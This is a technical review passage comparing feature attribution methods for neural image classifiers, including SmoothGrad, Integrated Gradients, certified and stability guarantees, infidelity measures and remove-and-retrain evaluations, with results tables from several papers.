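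They compared 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks. In maps computed at the input pixels, the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and similar methods had almost no certified pixels. Among the methods that work backwards from the output, only those using layer-wise relevance propagation had more. RISE, which scores pixels by hiding random parts of the image, did best. But each RISE map already averages 6,000 masked images, so certifying one photograph takes 600,000 runs of the classifier.

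The raw gradient shows that a certified map can be useless. Computed at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 and enlarged to the size of the image, it had one of the highest rates of certified pixels because it produces nearly the same grid pattern for every picture. Anani and colleagues also arranged four photographs of different classes in a square and checked whether the certified pixels fell in the photograph of the class being explained. For the raw gradient, they did so about as often as chance would predict.

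### Guarantees about the prediction

The certificates so far fix k and check whether the same features stay on top when the input changes. Another kind fixes the selected features and checks whether they are enough to determine the prediction. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) shows a photograph of a goldfish with only the top 25% of its patches visible. A vision transformer gives "goldfish" a probability of 96%. When one more patch is uncovered, its top prediction becomes "axolotl", at 55%.

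Their guarantee, which later work calls hard stability, rules this out for any addition of up to r features. It requires a smoothed classifier that hides each feature at random, keeps it with probability λ, and averages the predictions over many such masks. Adding one feature to the selected set matters only under the masks that keep it, so it can change a class probability by at most λ. The gap between the two leading classes therefore shrinks by at most 2λ per added feature, which gives

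r = (gap between the two leading classes) / (2λ).

With λ = 1/4 and a gap of 0.9, r is 1.8, so adding any one feature doesn't change the prediction. The gap can't exceed 1, so λ has to be 1/2 or less to guarantee anything. The classifier then has to work with at least half the features hidden on average, which lowers its accuracy. The guarantee applies only to this smoothed classifier, not the original.

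*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the requirement that every addition leave the prediction unchanged. It defines soft stability as the share of all possible additions of up to r features that do so. One can estimate this share by trying random additions on the original model, without smoothing. Estimating it to within ε with confidence 1 − δ takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) trials. In an example from an earlier draft of the paper, 96.7% of 150 trials left the prediction unchanged, so the true share is at least 86.7% with 90% confidence.

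This still allows a single patch to flip the prediction. Random sampling also tests few small additions. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, images had 196 patches and the explanation contained a quarter of them. For r = 4, about 97% of the possible additions consist of exactly four patches, so the result hardly depends on the effect of adding a single patch.

On a vision transformer, the sets chosen by LIME and SHAP were more stable than those chosen by gradient-based methods, and all were more stable than random sets. On the language model RoBERTa, the differences between methods were less clear. Jin and colleagues also found that hiding fewer than half the features often improved soft stability with little loss of accuracy, although this is too little smoothing for a useful hard guarantee.

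A stable set is not necessarily a good explanation, since selecting every feature is perfectly stable. The definition also compares predictions only with the model's prediction from the selected features, which can differ from its prediction for the full input. A set of features from a picture of a goldfish could therefore count as stable even if the model predicts "axolotl" from them.

Formal verification gives a stricter guarantee. *FAME* (2026) looks for a small set of features that provably fixes the prediction however the other features vary within a given range. For classifiers that take a majority vote over random subsets of the features, *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) guarantees that if an attacker changes the prediction by altering a few features, at least a certain number of those features appear among the top-ranked ones, whereas an unchanged ranking would hide the attack.

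## Does smoothing make the scores less faithful?

Two studies appear to contradict each other. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, conclude that smoothing increases stability but reduces fidelity. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, conclude that the right amount of smoothing improves both. Part of the difficulty is that papers use these terms differently. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, reviewed the field's mathematical definitions and found that what one paper calls robustness, another may call stability or even fidelity.

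### Distance from the raw map

Ye and Farnia define the fidelity error as the expected Euclidean distance between the smoothed map and the raw map, for the worst choice of training set and input. For SmoothGrad they prove that it is at most

Λσ√m,

where m is the number of input features and Λ depends on limits on the size of the network's weights. The proof has two steps. Moving the input by z changes the gradient by at most Λ times the length of z, and a Gaussian noise vector with m entries has an average length of at most σ√m. For a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients the bound is 3C + 1 times as large, where C is the maximum length of the input.

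The bound is very loose for photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has √m ≈ 388. In a five-layer network with every limit on the weights set to 1, Λ is 4, so σ = 0.15 gives a bound of about 233. But no gradient of such a network can be longer than 1, so the two maps are never more than 2 apart. The bound improves on this limit only if σ is below about 0.0013.

The bound also doesn't account for cancellation. If the output is a quadratic function of the input, the changes that noise causes in the gradient average to zero, so the smoothed map equals the raw one at every noise level. The proof also assumes that the slope of each unit changes gradually, which rules out ReLU. For example, a two-layer ReLU network can compute |x|, for which the bound is about 2.8σ. But just above x = 0, the raw gradient is 1 and the smoothed one is close to 0, so the true distance is close to 1 however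 small σ is.

Independently of the proof, Ye and Farnia measured the average distance between smoothed and raw maps for a ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. The distance rose consistently with σ on both. They also trained ten networks on separate parts of ImageNet. They treated the raw map as the ground truth, and called the distance from it bias and the spread between the ten networks variance. As σ went from 0 to 30% of the value range, bias rose and variance fell.

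An increase is expected, since the distance is zero without noise and cannot be negative. Shrinkage also adds to the distance, though it doesn't change the ranking by itself. The top-k overlap between the smoothed and raw maps would measure how much the ranking changes, but Ye and Farnia report only the distance. The earlier doubt about whether their software squared the gradients applies here too.

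They don't advise against smoothing. In their view, someone debugging a model's misclassification needs a map that is faithful to that model, while someone using a model to discover a pattern in the world, such as signs of anaemia in photographs of the retina, needs a map that would stay much the same if the model were retrained.

### Infidelity and max-sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues judge scores by how well they predict changes in the output. Suppose we change the input from x to x − I. If the scores are Φ, the predicted fall in the output is I·Φ, the sum over all features of the change times the score. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction over random changes I:

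INFD(Φ, f, x) = E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

For the earlier function 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, removing the feature means I = 1. The raw gradient predicts a fall of 0.034 and the actual fall is 0.993, so the infidelity is 0.92. Smoothing with σ = 0.2 lowers it only to 0.88. Integrated Gradients gives a score of 0.993, which has an infidelity of zero.

The definition of infidelity includes the distribution of the perturbation I, and different distributions favour different methods. Yeh and colleagues show that the raw gradient has the lowest infidelity when the perturbation changes one feature at a time by a vanishingly small amount. Occlusion blanks out each feature and records the fall in the output. When the perturbation sets one feature at a time to zero, the scores with the lowest infidelity, multiplied by the feature values, equal the occlusion scores. A particular distribution over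 subsets of features gives Shapley values.

Their second measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the scores when the input moves by at most r:

SENS_MAX(Φ, f, x, r) = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

A constant map would again score perfectly, so Yeh and colleagues don't recommend minimising sensitivity alone. But they prove that if the scores change much faster than the model's output, infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. The same change to two almost identical inputs has almost the same effect on the output, so two very different sets of scores can't both predict that effect well. This is the basic argument that smoothing might improve the scores.

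### The smoothing theorem

Their first theorem, on stability, shows that the max-sensitivity of the smoothed scores at x is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original scores over the noisy copies. Smoothing can still raise max-sensitivity at some inputs. For example, the raw gradient of |x| is 1 everywhere within a radius of 0.1 around x = 0.3, so its max-sensitivity there is zero. With σ = 0.2, the smoothed gradient drops from 0.87 to 0.68 as x moves from 0.3 to 0.2.

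Their second theorem gives a similar bound for infidelity:

INFD(smoothed scores at x) ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × (average INFD of the original scores over the noisy copies).

C₁ is small if the model's response to I differs little between x and the noisy copies, relative to the error in predicting the response at x from the copies' scores. C₂ is the square of the average prediction error divided by the average squared error, so it is at most 1. It is small if the errors mostly cancel because some copies' scores predict too large a change and others too small a one. Both constants take the worst case over all inputs.

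The paper states the condition as C₁ ≤ 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is too loose. If C₁ is above 1/4, the factor is negative, but infidelity can't be negative. The proof works for C₁ below 1/4, and the factor is then below 1 only if C₂ < 1 − 2√C₁. If C₁ = 0.04, for example, C₂ has to be below 0.6.

The theorem covers the case where the model behaves consistently across the neighbourhood but its scores vary sharply, with errors that largely cancel. If the scores are already smooth, little cancels, C₂ is close to 1, and the theorem does not guarantee an improvement. The theorem also compares the infidelity of the smoothed scores with the average infidelity across the neighbourhood, which Yeh and colleagues say is usually very close to the infidelity at x.

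### Measured values

Yeh and colleagues tested three gradient methods on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with and without smoothing over 200 noisy copies. One method, guided backpropagation, discards negative signals as the gradient passes back through the ReLU units. The table gives averages over 50 images, before and after smoothing. In the rows marked "× pixel", each score is multiplied by the pixel's value.

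| Data | Method | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.85 → 0.23 | 4.13 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, × pixel | Raw gradient | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.88 → 1.72 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.58 → 0.29 | 2.38 → 1.88 |
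| CIFAR-10, × pixel | Raw gradient | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 1.18 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.93 |
| ImageNet, × pixel | Raw gradient | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

Smoothing never worsened sensitivity or infidelity in Yeh and colleagues' results. They write that it improved both in every case, but to two decimal places, the sensitivity of the raw gradient on CIFAR-10 and the infidelity of guided backpropagation on ImageNet didn't change. Shrinkage doesn't explain the gains, because they scaled every map to length 1 before measuring sensitivity and multiplied each map by the best-fitting constant before measuring infidelity.

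Smoothing reduced infidelity substantially only for the digits. On ImageNet, it lowered the raw gradient's infidelity from 0.25 to 0.24, while scores computed to minimise infidelity reached 0.04. The comparison favours those scores, but it shows that much lower infidelity was possible.

### Why both results can hold

Ye and Farnia compare the smoothed scores with the slope at exactly x, while Yeh and colleagues compare them with the output's response to sizeable changes. Sarpong and Commey write that stability and fidelity are "not strictly opposed", and that the real conflict is between fidelity at x and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood defined by the distribution of I.

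We can make this exact if the perturbations match the smoothing noise. Let I be Gaussian with the same σ as SmoothGrad. The scores with the lowest infidelity are then the slopes of a least-squares linear fit to the outputs at the noisy copies, and Agarwal and colleagues showed that this is what SmoothGrad converges to. For any other scores Φ,

INFD(Φ) = INFD(SmoothGrad) + σ² × ‖Φ − SmoothGrad‖².

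If Φ is the raw gradient, the last distance is the one that Ye and Farnia measure. A larger distance means that the smoothed map is less faithful by their measure, but it also means that smoothing has lowered infidelity, the measure Yeh and colleagues use, by a larger amount.

Whether smoothing lowers the infidelity depends on how its width compares with the size of the perturbations. In the earlier case of |x| at x = 0.1, smoothing with σ = 0.2 lowers the gradient from 1 to 0.38. For perturbations of standard deviation 0.2, this lowers the infidelity from 0.034 to 0.018. For perturbations of standard deviation 0.05, which rarely reach the corner at zero, it raises the infidelity about 15-fold, from 0.00006 to 0.00087. Smoothing more widely than the changes we care about makes the scores worse at predicting those changes. Similarly, the correct order in the sine example depended on the size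 of the step.

Yeh and colleagues give an example with two features, a and b, in which the output climbs like a staircase. The raw gradient is (1, 0) at the point (20, 11.9), so only a seems to matter, but it is (0, 1) at (20, 12.1), where only b seems to matter. Raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the output from 16 to 18, although the raw gradient at the starting point predicts no change. Smoothing over a very wide neighbourhood gives about (0.5, 0.5), which ties the two features in the ranking and correctly predicts the increase of 2. If b rises by only 0.05, the raw gradient correctly predicts no change, while the smoothed scores wrongly predict a small increase.

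The perturbations in the experiments did not match the smoothing. The smoothing noise was uniform and shifted each pixel by at most 0.2. For the first three rows of the table, the perturbation replaced the whole digit with a black image plus noise. For the others, it blanked out square patches, up to 10 by 10 pixels on MNIST and from 10 by 10 to 30 by 30 on ImageNet. The identity above therefore doesn't apply, and infidelity was not guaranteed to fall. It fell anyway, which is better evidence for smoothing than a matched test would have been, since SmoothGrad does best on a matched Gaussian test by construction.

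In Yeh and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the most stable scores were not the most faithful ones by their measure. As they increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

The identity also requires signed gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that only the signed average is the gradient of a smoothed model. Taking absolute values or squares before averaging removes the direction of each effect, so the result can't be used to predict whether the output will rise or fall.

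Further tests by Yeh and colleagues suggest that lower infidelity has limited practical value. They trained classifiers on pictures with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, so that one model relied on the image and another on the caption. Sixteen people tried to tell from the attribution maps which half each model used. Smoothing lowered the infidelity of the raw gradient from 0.55 to 0.38, but raised people's accuracy only from 47% to 50%, which is one more correct answer out of 32 and no better than guessing. Scores that minimised infidelity gave 88%, but the perturbations used for them removed exactly one half of the picture and so were built around the question people had to answer.

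In the other test, they randomised the last layer of a ResNet-50 and correlated the pixel ranks before and after. A faithful map should change a lot. Smoothing the raw gradient lowered the correlation from 0.17 to 0.10 for signed scores, but raised it from 0.57 to 0.62 for absolute values, which most rankings use. So smoothing made the ranking by absolute value slightly less dependent on what the last layer had learned.

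### High-frequency information

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off in terms of frequencies. We can write a network's output as a sum of waves in the input values. High-frequency waves rise and fall within a small change of the input. Gaussian smoothing multiplies a wave of frequency ω by e^(−σ²ω²/2). With σ = 0.2, it keeps 98% of a wave with ω = 1 and 0.03% of one with ω = 20.

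A smoothed map is therefore the gradient of a substitute model f̃ that lacks most of the high frequencies. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the two models' gradients, added up over the data:

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx.

For SmoothGrad, this gap is the square of Ye and Farnia's distance. The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so "faithfulness" in the title means fidelity to the raw map.

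For many methods, nobody can write down the substitute model, so Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the gap indirectly. They compute the expected frequency of each map, which is higher when scores vary more sharply between neighbouring pixels. They argue that in images, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, sharp transitions in the network show up as fine grain in its gradient map. They therefore use the change in expected frequency between the raw map and another method's map as a proxy for the gap. They convert the scores to ranks before computing the frequency, so shrinkage doesn't affect the result.

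The table gives averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000. The two small convolutional networks have the same design, except that one replaces ReLU with a smooth curve. ViT-B16 is a vision transformer.

| | Small network, ReLU | Small network, smooth units | ResNet50 | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected frequency of the raw gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| Gap: SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
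| Gap: Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Gap: Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

SmoothGrad removed about 27% of the expected frequency on the small ReLU network, 6% on ResNet50 and less than 1% on the transformer. The loss of fidelity from smoothing therefore seems to depend heavily on the network. But a small gap in expected frequency is weak evidence that two rankings agree, because a mirror image of the raw map would have no gap even though most of its top pixels would be in the wrong place.

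A large gap doesn't show that smoothing has removed anything important, either. A ripple of height 0.001 and frequency 1,000 has slopes of up to 1 but moves the output by at most 0.002. Losing this ripple adds as much to the gap as losing a wave with the same slopes that moves the output a hundred times as far. Mehrpanah and colleagues regard the grain in raw maps as a real property of the network, and Ghorbani and colleagues similarly point out that the raw gradient is correct at each input, but the grain can be real and still contribute almost nothing to the prediction.

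Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer to change the network. With smooth units, the raw gradient had an expected frequency of 0.202, lower than the 0.286 that SmoothGrad achieved on the ReLU network, and with no gap. In networks trained on three image datasets, with ten random seeds for each, sharper units consistently gave grainier maps. Changing the network helps only someone who can train a new model. ReLU networks also learned faster, so the team stopped training at a set accuracy to keep the comparison fair.

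Yeh and colleagues saw something similar with a digit classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. Its raw gradient had an infidelity of 0.36, compared with 2.42 for the ordinary classifier, and smoothing lowered it only to 0.35. Infidelity is in squared units of the output, so the difference between the classifiers may be partly because the adversarially trained one's output changes less overall.

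### Smoothing without noise

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients, the method with a temperature setting that Myana and colleagues proposed, smooths the scores without any random draws. At each step along its path, pixel i's share of the change in the output is

w_i = e^(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j e^(g_j²/τ),

where g_i is the pixel's gradient at that step and τ is the temperature. These are the most even shares possible for a given weighted average of the squared gradients. If three pixels have gradients of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 0.3 gives nearly everything to the first pixel. A temperature of 3 gives them 61%, 23% and 16%, and a temperature of 300 gives each about a third.

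At any single step, the shares have the same order as the squared gradients, whatever the temperature. Temperature can still change the final ranking because it affects how much a step with steep gradients counts compared with the others. At very high temperatures, the scores are nearly equal, and their order settles on that of the sum of squared gradients over the path, with each step weighted by its change in the output. Numerical rounding can then erase the remaining differences.

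Myana and colleagues split the change in a map when the input changes slightly into two parts. The first comes from the change in the model's output along the path, and its bound does not depend on the temperature τ. The second comes from the change in the shares, and its bound is proportional to 1/τ. Raising τ therefore helps less and less, because it shrinks only the second bound. The proof, like Ye and Farnia's, assumes that the gradient changes gradually.

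They tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000, and a temperature of 3 worked well for several of the networks. Faithfulness peaked at a middle temperature. Yeh and colleagues found a similar peak at a middle smoothing radius, using a different method and a different measure of faithfulness.

The table gives the area under the insertion curve on ImageNet. A higher area is better. IDGI also weights pixels by their squared gradients, but has no temperature.

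| Network | Integrated Gradients | IDGI | Entropy-regularized | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.395 | 0.492 | 0.489 | 0.183 |
| EfficientNet | 0.359 | 0.438 | 0.452 | 0.252 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.169 | 0.283 | 0.412 | 0.077 |
| ViT-Base | 0.535 | 0.692 | 0.693 | 0.367 |
| EVA-02 | 0.561 | 0.588 | 0.591 | 0.385 |
| DeiT3 | 0.644 | 0.734 | 0.732 | 0.429 |

The entropy-regularized method beat IDGI on four of the six networks, but by a clear margin only on MobileNetV4. Averaged over all networks and three tests of faithfulness, it led the strongest competing method by 0.44%. It was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method, though the stability measures give inflated scores to near-constant maps. So the temperature made the maps much more stable without making the ranking noticeably less faithful.

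SmoothGrad came last on all six networks. But the comparison didn't include the raw gradient, so we can't tell whether adding noise made the gradient's ranking better or worse.

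## Do the top-ranked features matter when they are removed?

SmoothGrad came last on all six networks in Myana and colleagues' insertion test, but that test runs the networks on half-erased images unlike any in their training data. Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to avoid this problem. It erases the top-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls. If a ranking puts the useful pixels first, the new network should do badly.

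### Remove and retrain

The original experiment, presented in 2019, used ResNet-50, then a standard image network, and had three steps:

1. Train the network on the original images and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times and average the results.

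Hooker and colleagues ran this test on 18 ranking methods, using ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They averaged over 15 noisy copies for each smoothed map, which leaves about 1.8 times as much sampling error as averaging over the usual 50.

Two of the rankings were controls that ignore the network. One was random, and the other came from an edge filter, which scores pixels by how sharply the image changes around them. With 90% of ImageNet pixels removed at random, the retrained network still reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 76.68% on clean images. Without retraining, the original network scored about 0.5% on the same kind of images. So most of the drop without retraining comes from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

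The table gives percent accuracy after retraining. Removing the top 90% of pixels leaves only the lowest-ranked tenth, so accuracy should be low if the ranking is good. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping only the highest-ranked tenth, where a good ranking should give high accuracy. On clean images, accuracy was 66.65% for Birdsnap and 84.54% for Food-101.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept | Food-101, top 90% removed | Food-101, top 10% kept |
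|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12 | 37.24 | 68.37 | 68.13 |
| Edge filter | 44.33 | 44.81 | 69.58 | 69.08 |
| Raw gradient | 56.08 | 57.51 | 78.36 | 78.82 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 64.64 | 83.14 | 83.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 55.32 | 8.34 | 73.05 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 55.03 | 15.69 | 74.24 |

When the top-ranked pixels are removed, the raw gradient does worse than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad does worse still. On Birdsnap, erasing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranks highest lowers accuracy by less than two points. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients, do far better than random. They also do far better than random on ImageNet, where removing 90% of the pixels left 66.75% accuracy for the raw gradient, 11.09% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.41% for VarGrad.

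Plain SmoothGrad helped one method, guided backpropagation. With 90% of Birdsnap pixels removed, it lowered accuracy from 59.76% to 47.71%, which was still worse than a random ranking.

### Separating the square from the noise

SmoothGrad may do badly because the unsquared methods rank pixels by signed score, which puts pixels with strongly negative gradients last and leaves useful pixels at both ends of the ranking. The accuracies in the table fit this explanation. They are almost the same for the unsquared methods whether the highest or the lowest tenth of pixels remains (64.64% and 65.02% for SmoothGrad on Birdsnap). For SmoothGrad-Squared, they are 55.32% and 12.40%. SmoothGrad's failure in ROAR is therefore weak evidence about the usual ranking by absolute value.

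Hooker and colleagues also squared single maps without adding noise. Squaring ranks features in the same order as taking absolute values, and it moved all three basic methods from worse than random to slightly better than random. So squaring explains only a small part of SmoothGrad-Squared's success, and the rest requires the noisy copies. Their accuracy table omits the remaining combination, which averages the signed gradients and then squares the result. Without it, we can't tell whether noise helps rankings by absolute value in general or only when squaring comes before averaging.

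In the reverse test, keeping SmoothGrad's top tenth of pixels preserves more accuracy than keeping SmoothGrad-Squared's, even though SmoothGrad-Squared is far better when the top pixels are removed. Hooker and colleagues give the reverse test little weight because most methods score within a narrow range on it, but the gap between these two at that level is more than nine points on Birdsnap and ten on Food-101.

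The two tests measure different things. Removing pixels destroys the information in a photograph only if every copy of it goes, which favours erasing whole objects. Keeping a thin scatter of pixels across the object may be enough to preserve the information, since neighbouring pixels largely duplicate each other. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appear to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels spread over the image.

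### What retraining changes

ROAR measures how much information about the label is left in the altered images, which can differ from what the original network responds to. In the earlier example, annual income and the ratio of debt to income are nearly interchangeable. If a credit model uses only income, a faithful ranking puts income first. But if we delete income and retrain, the new model learns to use the ratio instead, and accuracy hardly falls. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend removing features in several stages, so that a sudden drop in accuracy shows when the last duplicate has gone.

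They also showed the effect of retraining on artificial data. They fitted a linear model to 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label, and then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

In the ROAR paper's example, only four of the 16 features carry the signal, yet removing the other 12 without retraining lowers the model's accuracy. The paper presents this as evidence that retraining is necessary. But all 16 features also share a random disturbance, usually much larger than the signal. The best linear model uses the 12 "uninformative" features to estimate this disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore relies on the 12 features, and its accuracy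 falls when they are removed because the subtraction no longer works. A retrained model can do the subtraction with the four remaining features. The 12 features are not needed to predict the label, as ROAR indicates, but a faithful description of the original model would include them.

### The objection that ROAR favours blurred maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, argue that a map can get a better ROAR score while containing less information about the model. They first posted the argument in 2023. It starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If we alter a map without using the model again, for instance by blurring the map, we can't add information about the model. So if blurring improves the ROAR score, added information can't be the reason.

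A two-feature example proves that attribution maps can score better on ROAR after losing all information about the model. Each feature is an independent coin flip, and the label equals the first. Half of the maps rank the first feature higher and half the second, depending on the model or the method, so removing the top feature destroys the label information only half the time. A fixed map that always ranks the first feature higher contains no information about the model, but removing its top feature always destroys the label information, so its ROAR score is perfect.

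The example is somewhat artificial because every accurate model has to use the first feature, so the fixed map happens to describe them all correctly. A fixed map that favoured the second feature would have had the worst possible score.

A comparison of two random rankings raises a more serious concern about the 2019 results. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. The accuracies after retraining were as follows.

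| Share of the image removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither ranking uses the model, but the rectangle does far better because it leaves no neighbouring pixels for guessing the missing ones. The random control in the 2019 experiment used scattered pixels. On Birdsnap, SmoothGrad-Squared left 33.0% accuracy with half the pixels removed and 12.4% with 90% removed, no better than the rectangle's figures here. The comparison is rough because the datasets and training procedures differ. Still, scattered pixels are much easier to beat than they seemed, and a random rectangle would have been a better control for methods that remove whole objects.

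Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps on CUB-200, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using either a Gaussian filter or a filter that replaces each score with the highest score nearby. The Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the other filter in 74, though some differences were small. The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse. Across the unblurred methods, the smoothness of the mask alone accounted for 82–95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

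ROAD, a variant meant to stop the shape of the erased area from revealing the class, gave similar results (78 and 76 of 81), so it does not remove this bias.

SmoothGrad-Squared may still produce better scores despite this, because it runs the model again on every noisy copy and so is not limited by the data processing inequality. Blurring can also make a ranking more accurate without adding information, just as the average of ten thermometer readings is usually closer to the true temperature than a single reading. But we can't determine from ROAR alone how much of the gain comes from better scores and how much from removing solid patches. One could test this by comparing SmoothGrad-Squared with a squared single gradient blurred until its masks are equally smooth. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the masks next to the scores, but they don't advise abandoning ROAR.

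Researchers still use ROAR, usually alongside other tests. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that their version of Integrated Gradients had the best ROAR score on CIFAR-10, and took this to show that it identifies the important features most accurately. The method was also designed to give less speckled maps, so ROAR's bias towards smooth masks may explain some of its lead. It also had the best ROAD scores on three ImageNet networks, but ROAD shares the bias. These comparisons did not include SmoothGrad.

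### SmoothGrad in recent tests without retraining

Retraining a network for every method and removal level takes a lot of computation, so most recent studies keep the original network. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest recent comparison of SmoothGrad with the raw gradient. It introduces SEAMS, a method that searches for a small set of pixels sufficient to preserve a model's output. One of its tests ran a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Small, on photographs of premature babies' retinas and removed the lowest-ranked pixels first. A better ranking keeps the class probability high for longer, which gives a larger area under the probability curve.

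SEAMS scored 65.89, SmoothGrad 62.79, Integrated Gradients 61.44 and the raw gradient 58.58. SEAMS's lead was statistically significant over the raw gradient but not over SmoothGrad. This is moderate evidence that smoothing helped on this network, though it is not a direct test of SmoothGrad against the raw gradient.

Trędowicz and colleagues used ImageNet and two vision transformers to compare SmoothGrad with the gradient multiplied by the pixel value. They ran the same deletion test and a second test in which they kept only the top 10% of pixels, filled in the rest from their surroundings with a little noise, and recorded the probability of the class. Higher is better in every column.

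| Method | Deletion, ViT-B/16 | Deletion, DeiT-III | Top 10% kept, ViT-B/16 | Top 10% kept, DeiT-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 71.6 | 74.2 | 76.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.0 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Gradient × pixel | 41.7 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 40.2 | 45.1 | 14.3 | 13.5 |

The methods rank differently in the two tests, even with the same images and the same maps. On DeiT-III, SmoothGrad beats the gradient times the pixel value by 17 points in the deletion test but loses to it by 16 points when only the top 10% of pixels remain. The deletion score depends on almost the whole ranking, while the second test depends only on which pixels reach the top 10%. The second test is therefore more relevant to someone who reads only a top-k set, and SmoothGrad had the lowest score of any method on that test for both transformers.

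SEAMS came first throughout, but it directly optimises something close to what both tests measure. On a subset of 100 images, running its search for 500 steps instead of 50 raised its deletion score from 64.9 to 68.3 but lowered its score on the test that keeps the top 10% of features, from 79.6 to 73.1.

In a third test, Trędowicz and colleagues changed pixels instead of removing them, searching for small changes to the top 5% of pixels that would alter the model's prediction. On ViT-B/16, changes of up to 8 intensity levels altered the prediction for 92.6% of images when applied to the pixels chosen by SmoothGrad, 97.5% for the gradient times the pixel value, and 85.2% for SEAMS. They consider a low rate better because it means the selected evidence is hard to disturb. But if the question is whether the top pixels strongly influence the output, a high rate is better, and SEAMS ranks last.

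There is less evidence for language models. *GrAInS* (2025), which steers language and vision-language models through their most influential tokens, tried the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and reports that Integrated Gradients gave the most reliable attributions for both kinds of model. This result doesn't show whether SmoothGrad improved on the raw gradient.

These comparisons each report one SmoothGrad score per model, so they can't show whether a different noise level would have changed SmoothGrad's rank.

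### The filling can decide the winner

Tests without retraining also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with 11 replacements, including zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly from one replacement to another.

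The insertion ranking was steadier because about 80% of the score came from images whose internal features in the network were far from those of the training data. A method can therefore score well by quickly making the image look normal to the network, which weakens Myana and colleagues' insertion result for SmoothGrad. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, as Møller and colleagues did to evaluate Ra-NEM, did not make the ranking independent of the filling either.

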